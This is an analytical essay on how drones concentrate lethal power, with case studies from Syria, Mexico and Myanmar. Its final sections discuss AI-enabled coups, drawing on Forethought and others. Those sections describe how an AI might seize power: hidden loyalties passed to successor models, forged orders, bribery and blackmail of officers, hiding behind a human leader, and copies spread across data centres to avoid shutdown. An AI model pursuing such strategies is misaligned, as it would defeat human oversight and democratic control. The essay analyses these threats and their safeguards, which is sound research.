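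Stored drones also become less useful in a war like the one in Ukraine. Ukrainian manufacturers keep changing their models, partly to stay ahead of Russian jamming, and a drone stored for a year may use a frequency that the enemy now blocks. A president could still use old drones against people without jammers, but the batteries would wear out well before nine years.

He needs even fewer drones if he mostly wants to watch the building. The ten drones that the 18 people kept in the air make 480 flights a day. If one flight in a hundred ends in a crash, he loses about five drones a day, and a stock of 1,000 lasts almost seven months. His seizure of power will have succeeded or failed by then, so he can leave the drone makers and their Chinese suppliers out of his plans, as long as the staff of one depot hand over what it holds. But other commanders can also stockpile drones. If the garrison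 outside the city has 1,000 of its own, he can't disarm it by closing the factories.

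## Do cheap drones also arm the people who would resist?

The president may have other opponents with drones besides the garrison outside the capital. An FPV drone costs hundreds of dollars and is close to what Quigley called an amateur weapon. If almost anyone can get one, drones may do more to arm a ruler's opponents than to reduce his need for infantry.

Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage (2025), in *On the Horizon*, argue that the barriers to using armed drones are still falling for both governments and non-state groups. Rebels may gain more from this than governments, because most governments already had aircraft and most rebels had none.

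### Concentration within an army and across a society

Drones can concentrate lethal capacity within an army while spreading it across the surrounding society. Fewer of the army's members may do most of the killing, while more groups in the society become able to kill on a large scale.

Suppose a country has an army of 100,000 and one small rebel group. After drones become cheap, the army gets more lethal and nine more groups arm themselves. These numbers are invented:

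| | Before drones | After drones |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties the army can inflict in a month | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| The army's main specialists | 10,000 gunners, who inflict 600 | 3,000 drone operators, who inflict 1,500 |
| Specialists' share of the army's killing | 60% | 75% |
| Casualties rebels can inflict in a month | 50, by one group | 1,000, by ten groups |
| Army's share of the country's lethal capacity | 95% | 67% |

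A controller who wants to use the army's most lethal weapons now needs 3,000 people to act instead of 10,000, but he also has to defeat, deter or buy off ten armed groups instead of one. The Ukrainian casualty figures are evidence only about how concentrated lethal power is within an army. Evidence about a whole society has to come from countries where rebels and criminals have drones.

### Syria in 2024

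Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group that controlled part of north-western Syria, began an offensive against President Bashar al-Assad on 27 November 2024 and took Damascus on 8 December. Its specialist drone unit, the Shaheen Brigade, made as many as 20 strikes a day on tanks, artillery, helicopters and troops, according to *Hayat Tahrir al-Sham's Drone Force* (Dass, 2024). The brigade also reportedly killed three brigadier generals.

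Dass gives no figure for the size of the brigade. At the USF's average of 15.2 hits a month per crew, 20 strikes a day would take about 40 crews, or 120 to 160 people. Fewer people could have done it if they worked at full intensity for the eleven days, but this estimate excludes the people who built the drones. Ignatius reports in *Syrian rebels had help from Ukraine in humiliating Russia* that Ukraine also sent about 20 experienced operators and 150 FPV drones a few weeks before the offensive. The drones would have lasted about a week at 20 strikes a day. Western intelligence sources told him that the aid played only a modest role.

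HTS, a Syrian rebel group, had started making drones by 2019. *The Drones of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham* (McDonald 2024) describes small workshops in safe houses, where teams assembled imported parts and 3D-printed those they couldn't buy. Russian and Syrian aircraft had trouble finding the workshops, and HTS could withstand the loss of one. But HTS also ran a military academy and governed its own territory, which few rebel groups can do.

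So a few hundred people at most gave HTS something like an air force. It is much less clear that they decided the outcome. McDonald thinks HTS won mainly because it had become more professional and its enemy was weak.

An earlier battle supports this view. In February 2020, Turkish aircraft and artillery killed more than 400 of Assad's soldiers in eight days, including everyone in one brigade's command room. His troops still largely held their ground, according to Syria Revisited's *The Slow Collapse of the Syrian Army*. By 2024, Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah had withdrawn much of their support, and the army had discharged nearly 25,000 reservists. Officers took bribes to let soldiers stay at home. One conscript told Reuters that his outpost had three men instead of nine, according to Citizen Digital's *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria*.

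Senior commanders had also stopped leading from the front, so many companies near Aleppo had to decide for themselves whether to fight. Drones may have made this worse, since they could reach officers who thought themselves safe in the rear. HTS also used drones to drop leaflets encouraging people to defect.

Assad still had loyalist units that could have defended Damascus for a while. Sayigh (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Military Fall* that the army's senior command gave up on him after he let soldiers' living standards collapse and could no longer obtain foreign help. HTS needed those commanders to stand aside, and they did. A few more weeks of resistance would have better tested what HTS's drones could do.

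### Criminal groups in Mexico and Colombia

Mexican cartels have used drones for years without trying to overthrow the government. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that cartel drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with 260 in the first half of 2023. Better reporting may explain some of the increase, but probably not most of it.

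There seems to be no public count of the cartels' drone operators. The cartels evidently didn't need much outside help to get started. Ukrainian counterintelligence has investigated reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones, but the attacks had already increased twentyfold by the time Ukraine created the legion in 2022.

Mexico's cartels have used drones to drop explosives on rivals, soldiers and villages, and some residents of Michoacán have fled. In Colombia, officials said that an armed group used a drone to bring down a police helicopter in August 2025, an attack that killed at least 12 officers. Drones therefore let armed groups in both countries threaten people and places they could not easily reach before. Their power still depends on gunmen, drug money and officials who take bribes. Drones suit these groups, which mostly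 need to keep the police away.

The attacks are also few by military standards. The USF hit about 260 targets every three hours in early November 2026. Cheap drones have let more groups kill from the air but haven't made these groups equal to an army.

### Myanmar's resistance

Assad fell before his army could adapt to the rebels' drones, but Myanmar's army has had several years to adapt to those of its own opponents. After it seized power from an elected government on 1 February 2021 and killed hundreds of protesters, many people took up arms, though they had few rifles and no aircraft.

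Their first reported drone attack took place that December, according to *The war from the sky* (2025), a study by ACLED, which records armed conflicts. By mid-2025, ACLED had recorded more than 2,100 drone strike events by resistance groups. It counts all strikes on one place in one day as a single event and leaves out strikes during battles, so there were many more individual attacks.

ACLED describes specialist units such as Federal Wings, and one organisation that trains drone crews for other groups, but it does not estimate the number of operators. The resistance consists of hundreds of armed groups, so its operators answer to many leaders. This is close to the diffusion objection's prediction that many groups can attack from the air, each with a small number of specialists.

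Drones were most effective when experienced armies used them in joint operations. In October 2023, three ethnic armies launched Operation 1027 in northern Shan State, near the Chinese border. They probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs, mostly from agricultural drones bought from Chinese shops, according to *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026). By the end of 2024, resistance groups held more than 40% of Myanmar, while the junta had stable control of only 21%.

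For decades the junta's forces had held fortified hilltop bases that rebels without artillery could hardly attack. With drones, the rebels could bomb those bases until infantry overran them. But the junta's army was also exhausted after nearly three years of fighting, and the rebels used the artillery they captured at one base to attack the next. Arnold considers drones essential to the offensive, though not sufficient.

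### How the junta caught up

A government can respond to rebel drones by buying more drones than the rebels, jamming their signals, cutting off their supplies and shooting their drones down. Myanmar's junta has tried all four. In mid-2024 it bought 2,000 to 3,000 agricultural drones from China, and in July it set up a Directorate of Drone Warfare, which got help from China and Russia. The effect was not immediate. Four rebel fighters told Reuters in 2024 that they had seen only a handful of the junta's drones at a time.

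The junta also installed jammers at almost all its major bases. The jammers could block four frequency channels at up to a kilometre, while most resistance drones could use only three. One small group went back to fighting on the ground after it lost seven drones. In September 2024, the junta asked China to stop exports of drone parts to the resistance, and China began to restrict these exports that November. An agricultural drone that cost $3,000 in 2023 cost about $6,250 by 2025, partly because smugglers had to use longer routes.

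Such price increases raise the cost of bombing much more when drones are also jammed. A bomber drone can fly many times, so its cost per flight is its price divided by the number of flights it makes before it is lost. Suppose a group used to lose a $3,000 drone on 5% of flights. Each drone would last 20 flights on average, at $150 a flight. If the price rises to $6,250 and jammers bring down drones on half of all flights, each drone lasts two flights on average and a flight costs $3,125. That is about 21 times the earlier cost per flight, though the price of a drone has only about doubled.

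Resistance groups in Myanmar lost their lead in recorded drone strikes in about a year. They made more than 130 in January 2024, and the junta made five or six, according to DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare*. In February 2025 they made fewer than 40, and the junta made nearly 50. A year later, Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026) recorded 15 drone strike events in two weeks, 13 of them by the junta.

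Jamming and shortages probably don't explain the whole decline, because groups that attack fewer bases also fly fewer drones. The three armies behind Operation 1027 had captured most of their home areas by the end of 2024, and China was pressing them to stop. One signed a ceasefire in January 2025.

Drones were only one reason for the junta's recovery. It carried out 1,134 airstrikes between January and May 2025, up from 640 in the same months of 2024. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Escalating Aerial Attacks Across Key Conflict Zones* recorded 67 aerial attacks over two weeks in early 2026. Aeroplanes still carried out 43 of them, while drones carried out 10.

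The junta also needed many more soldiers, because its jets, thousands of drones and two powerful allies could not replace infantry when it tried to retake the country. It began conscription in February 2024 and used more than 70,000 new conscripts in its 2025 offensives. That summer it retook several towns and reopened important highways, but it did not recover most of the towns or the large rural areas it had lost.

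### The limits of jamming and interception

Rebels can get around some of these defences. In 2023, FPV drones in Ukraine mostly used two radio bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and Molloy reports that jammers at the front could not cover the whole range. If two large armies leave such gaps, a weaker government will probably leave more.

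Fibre-optic drones would get past the jammers, but it is unclear how far Myanmar's resistance has adopted them. Arnold says the resistance did not shift to them even in 2025, while Narang (2025) reports that it did. The junta and a local ally use Chinese-made fibre-optic drones that carry a 60-millimetre grenade, according to BNI's *Junta launches suicide drone attacks on villages in Mawkmai*.

Governments are also better at intercepting drones, because they can afford radars and air defences around important sites. On 12 February 2026, resistance forces sent FPV drones against the airport in Myitkyina, in northern Myanmar. The junta said it had intercepted them all without damage, according to BNI's *Myitkyina airport targeted by FPV drones*, though it would have had little reason to admit a hit. Resistance groups have few jammers and little air defence, according to The Star's *Junta regains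 ground with drones, 'human waves'* (2025), so the junta's drones face much less opposition.

### When drones favour a ruler and when they favour rebels

Drones help whichever side is harder to find. Myanmar's rebels did well while they could hide in the countryside and bomb the junta's bases, whose locations everyone knew. Once they held towns, they had to defend fixed positions, and the junta's drones and aircraft killed more of them. A ruler always has fixed positions to defend, such as barracks, ministries and power stations. Rebels who don't try to hold territory can keep attacking these for years, as long as they can get drones.

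Whether a resistance group can get drones often depends on a foreign government. HTS had its own territory and workshops, and Ukraine sent it drone operators. Myanmar's resistance bought its drones from ordinary shops until China restricted the trade. A ruler is much better off when neighbouring governments will close their borders to his opponents than when they want him overthrown.

The army's loyalty matters even more. Assad's commanders stopped fighting within two weeks, while Myanmar's army kept fighting after it had lost much of the country. The rebels' drones were not obviously better in Syria than in Myanmar. The outcomes depended mostly on whether soldiers and foreign allies still thought the government was worth defending.

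Having more armed groups also doesn't produce a force that can replace the government. The Centre on Armed Groups' *Drone warfare and technological change in Myanmar* finds that decentralised drone use has fragmented the resistance's command and made large operations harder to coordinate. The junta can also use air power to stop rebels from governing places it can't retake. By May 2025, its drone strikes had killed at least 191 people, including at least 158 civilians, and its air attacks had destroyed clinics, markets and schools. Drones may therefore leave a country with several forces that can stop one another from ruling it.

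New rebel groups are unlikely to arm themselves quickly enough to stop a coup. Myanmar's resistance made its first reported drone attack ten months after the army took power, and HTS prepared for years. When the president surrounds parliament, the drones that could stop him belong mainly to the garrison and other military units, so he must persuade their crews to stand aside. If he is still in power a year later, he may also face armed rebels who were students or farmers at the time of the coup.

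## Would an AI need the cooperation of fewer people than a human ruler?

A president who sends drones to surround parliament needs crews to fly them, and the crews may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that people's reluctance to follow unlawful orders has always limited what rulers can do, and that AI could remove this limit. If machines could do everything soldiers do, whoever controlled the machines would not have to persuade anyone to fight.

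The report is mainly about people who use AI to seize power, such as heads of state, military officials and the executives of AI companies. An AI system that tried to take power for itself would share some of their advantages but lack others that a president has.

### Replacing soldiers who might refuse

Established democracies rarely have military coups. Forethought attributes this to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. In a later interview on the AXRP podcast, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that a US president who wanted to overturn the constitution would get little help from the armed forces. But he thought current law might allow military robots that simply obey the commander-in-chief.

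Soldiers can't be relied on to refuse orders to attack civilians, as the Chinese army showed when it fired on protesters in Beijing in 1989. Automation would therefore make the most difference in countries where soldiers are now least willing to help with a coup.

Forethought describes four ways to gain control of an automated force, one of which is that a government might build its weapons to obey one person. Heads of state are often the formal commanders of their armed forces, which gives them a respectable reason to ask for this. In one of the report's scenarios, a country under threat hurriedly buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which takes priority.

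The weapons might instead have a hidden loyalty to someone outside the chain of command, such as an executive at an AI company. The executive wouldn't have to work on weapons. If the company's AI systems designed their own successors, each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next, and an army might eventually buy a system that had it.

Someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else could also break into military systems, disable some and take over others. This would be easier if most of those systems ran the same software. Finally, a person who controlled automated laboratories and factories might build a private army. Today, building one would take many workers a long time, and some of them would probably report it.

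All of this assumes AI far beyond what existed in April 2025, when the report came out. Forethought means systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. It considered this plausible within five or ten years, but noted that experts disagree. Every route except the private army also requires armed forces to have widely deployed fully autonomous weapons. In late 2026, most attack drones still had pilots. Researchers had already trained AI models to hide their aims, but Forethought described this deception as basic and easy to discover.

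### How few soldiers have been enough

Forethought argues that a controller would not need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions. It cites three cases from Erica De Bruin's book on preventing coups: 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey in 1967 and ten in Ghana in 1981.

These forces were all smaller than a battalion, so the claim about numbers is, if anything, too cautious. But Gabon is a poor example of success, because French troops restored President Léon M'Ba within two days. That coup also took place in February 1964, not in 1963 as the report states. The plotters in Dahomey and Ghana did bring down their governments. Because the three cases were picked to show that small forces can win, they can't show how often such forces lose. The 2016 coup attempt in Turkey failed with a much larger force.

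The winners needed so few soldiers because the rest of the army stood aside. Davidson expects the same of an automated army. He told AXRP that having 10% of the systems secretly loyal to a plotter would be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

Human soldiers often stand aside because they think a coup has already succeeded. Machines might stand aside because cautious designers had programmed them to stop whenever it was unclear who was in charge. That rule, though meant to keep the army out of politics, could let whoever controlled the few units without it take the capital. Coups could become harder than they are now if machines were instead programmed to keep defending the elected government whatever messages they received, because plotters could not stop them, as they might stop a colonel, by seizing a television studio and claiming to have won.

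### States that no longer need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. It argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people to take part. Workers in the United States have received about 60% of national income for over a century. If AI did most of their work, states would get most of their revenue by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to give citizens a say.

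Taxpayers would then lose the bargaining power they have even under a ruler with a small army. Citizens might still be well off if the government shared the profits with them, but they would depend on its willingness to do so.

The same reasoning applies to security forces. A government with automated police and soldiers would not have to keep hundreds of thousands of armed people content, or worry that they might side with a crowd of their own relatives. This could happen without anyone giving an unlawful order. The interior ministry could replace a few guards each year because machines were cheaper, until too few human officers remained for a protest to divide the police.

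Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where officers who had seized power eventually returned it to civilians because so many people were dissatisfied with how they ran the country. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI might let a military government replace the people who will not cooperate, so that it no longer has to fear losing power this way.

A state would have to automate both its economy and its security forces to become as independent of its citizens as Kulveit and colleagues fear. No government has yet come close to such independence. Even rulers who live on oil revenue need people to serve in the army and police.

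### A president and an AI with the same drone company

As long as people fly the drones, an AI controller would have to win over many of the same people as a human one. For example, if a president and an AI system each wanted the same company of 100 people to surround parliament with drones, both would need the cooperation of many of those 100 people.

The president can promote the company's commander, raise everyone's pay and promise pardons. The crews have reason to believe him because he already has the power to do these things. He can also have people arrested if they refuse.

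An AI with access to money could offer bribes and hold a separate conversation with every member of the company at the same time. Davidson told AXRP that some recent studies of AI persuasion had surprised him. But persuading a stranger online is much easier than persuading an officer to commit a crime that could get him killed. An officer who takes a bribe also wants to know who will protect him afterward. An AI can't pardon him or appoint him to a command except through a person who has the authority. It could threaten to reveal his secrets, but it would need other people, or machines, to arrest him.

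The president also has an advantage over an AI when someone checks the orders. A suspicious crew member who phones the defence ministry will learn that the president did give the order, even if it is illegal. An AI without any authority would have to forge the order, and one such call could expose the forgery. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of calling someone who knows the truth. With 100 people, the chance that nobody does is 0.6%. If each pilot supervised five drones, 18 people could keep ten drones over one place, and the chance that none of them made such a call would be 40%. A smaller force would therefore help an AI that relied on deception, just as it helps a plotter who relies on secrecy. Armies could make forgery harder by requiring officers to confirm unusual orders in person.

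An AI would need fewer human planners. Copies of it could watch the reconnaissance video, draft orders and track the garrison outside the city, work that would otherwise require a staff the plotter trusted. But the president could use similar software for the same purpose, so this gives the AI little advantage over him.

The AI would also depend on people whom the president could do without, because its computers need electricity, cooling and repairs. Data centre staff might help it unknowingly by going to work as usual, but once someone asked them to cut the power, the AI would need them not to do so. Copies in several data centres would make the AI harder to shut down, but each centre has its own staff and owners who might discover what it was doing.

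An AI's biggest difficulty would probably come after its drones had surrounded parliament. Officers who dislike a president may still accept him if they expect him to win, but if an AI announced that it had taken power, each officer would have good reason to expect the others to resist. An AI would therefore do better to let a human leader appear to be in charge. Forethought considers the possibility that someone might stage a coup with AI systems that only appear to obey him, and that these systems might later take power for themselves.

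An AI that worked through the president would need everyone he needs, as well as the president himself. It might have to deceive only him, since the crews would be following genuine orders. This would reduce the number of people who must knowingly help the AI, but not the number who must act. As long as people fly and maintain the drones, an AI has no clear way to manage with fewer people than a president using the same technology.

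### Whether operators are a halfway stage

Relying on a small number of drone operators could make it easier to move to full automation. A government that has replaced much of its infantry with drone crews has fewer people left to replace. Its orders already travel over data links, and its pilots see their targets through a camera that software could also use. The videos that crews submit to prove their hits could help train that software. Armies also have military reasons to replace pilots, since jamming cuts the radio link to the drone and enemies target the crews.

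A ruler could benefit from automation long before it replaced every pilot. Suppose he needs 70% of a drone force to carry out an order so outrageous that each pilot has a 60% chance of refusing. With only human pilots, he can expect 40% of the force to obey. If obedient software flies half of the drones, he can expect 70%, made up of that half and 40% of the rest.

He could act even sooner if he needed only 100 of the 2,000 drones, because software would have to fly just one in 20. But the other 1,900 would still have pilots, and some of them might attack his 100. Partial automation can replace the people he needs to act for him without removing most of the people who could stop him.

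People may also remain in the force for a long time. Autopilots have flown most of each airline flight for decades, yet airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit. Both Ukraine and Russia are adding operators, because automation makes each one more useful. Operators understand the weapons better than most officials do, so an army that wanted to replace them would probably need their help to test the software. If they suspected the software was meant to replace them, they could refuse together or warn others.

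Without pilots, the force would still need ground crews. They couldn't turn back a drone that had no radio link, but they could refuse to launch it.

How urgently an army needs the technology partly determines which of these outcomes is more likely. Forethought expects military competition to push governments to deploy autonomous weapons before they have adequate safeguards. A country at war is more likely to accept this risk than an airline is to fly without pilots. The greatest danger may come after the war, when a government is left with autonomous weapons built to fight an invader and no longer needs most of the operators who could have refused to use them at home.

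### What else would have to fail

Even if a few people can wield much of an army's lethal capacity, that alone does not give an AI, or anyone else, a way to take over a country. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) analyses how AI could lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It points out that evidence for one step in such a process does not support all the others. To cause either outcome, a dangerous event has to begin, spread, get past the people trying to stop it, and leave no realistic way to recover. A government that hands many decisions to AI may still be able to take them back.

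For an AI that wants to seize power, those steps might include gaining access to a military network, getting enough people to follow its orders, and keeping courts, other commanders and foreign governments from intervening. Suppose five institutions could each stop the AI, and each has a 30% chance of failing. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.24%.

But the institutions' failures may not be independent. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that institutions which rely on the same AI models or infrastructure could fail together. A war or other emergency could also make them fail together, because people are more willing to accept unusual orders during one. If an emergency raises each institution's chance of failure to 80%, the chance that all five fail is 33%. If such an emergency has a 10% chance of happening, the overall chance that all five fail is about 3.5%,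 almost all of it due to the emergency. These numbers are invented, but they show why counting institutions is not enough to judge how well they protect a country.

Better hacking tools could weaken several institutions at once. *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post, argues that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself, reduces the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. Such disruption could help a small group at a decisive moment, for example by cutting off communications during a disputed election. But disrupting a government is much easier than controlling one, because an attacker who shuts down a ministry's computers still needs officials who will carry out his instructions.

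In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. These cases show that agents can enter civilian networks that nobody meant them to attack, but they are not evidence that agents could command an army or make people obey them.

### Proposed safeguards

Forethought recommends that armed forces buy autonomous weapons from several suppliers, so that no single company could subvert enough of them for a coup. The suppliers would also have to use AI from different developers, or all their drones might contain the same hidden loyalty. Independent auditors should look for such loyalties in the AI models and in the data and code used to train them. Buying from several companies protects better against a disloyal company than against a disloyal president, who could choose compliant suppliers.

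Forethought also wants military AI to obey the law even when a commander orders otherwise. This is difficult because the law is often unclear in the kind of crisis that leads to a coup. A president might find a loophole that human officers would dismiss but software would accept. A committee could settle unclear cases, but if every weapon obeyed it, the committee could stage a coup itself. The report considers banning autonomous weapons from domestic use, which would leave human soldiers to deal with an insurrection. It recommends that many independent groups test any such rule against unusual cases before an army relies on it.

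Another proposal is that no one person should direct enough autonomous weapons to carry out a coup. Generals might have to command large numbers of them through junior officers who each control a small group, or large operations might require approval from several people.

Suppose an army has 1,000 autonomous drones, and any officer has a 60% chance of refusing an unlawful order. If one officer controls them all, a president who gives such an order has a 40% chance of getting every drone. If 20 officers control 50 each and decide independently, the chance that he gets at least 700 drones is only 0.6%. But on average, eight of the 20 would obey and give him 400 drones, far more than he needs to surround parliament. The officers who refused would control the other 600, but those drones would protect parliament only if the officers were willing to use them.

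Wider access to AI could help more people notice a plot. Forethought recommends sharing powerful AI capabilities with legislators, auditors and other independent groups, so that a president or a company does not have much better advice and hacking tools than everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which treats takeover by people and takeover by AI as separate dangers, also recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, it gave early access to selected companies that maintain important computer systems so that they could fix weaknesses. The forum post on Mythos supports giving these companies early access but objects that a private company decided who could defend themselves.

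Forethought also proposes that people should be able to shut down autonomous weapons remotely with a simple switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. The switch would help against an AI that had taken control of the weapons, provided the AI could not disable it. But a president who controlled the switch could use it to ground the garrison's drones while his own kept flying over parliament.
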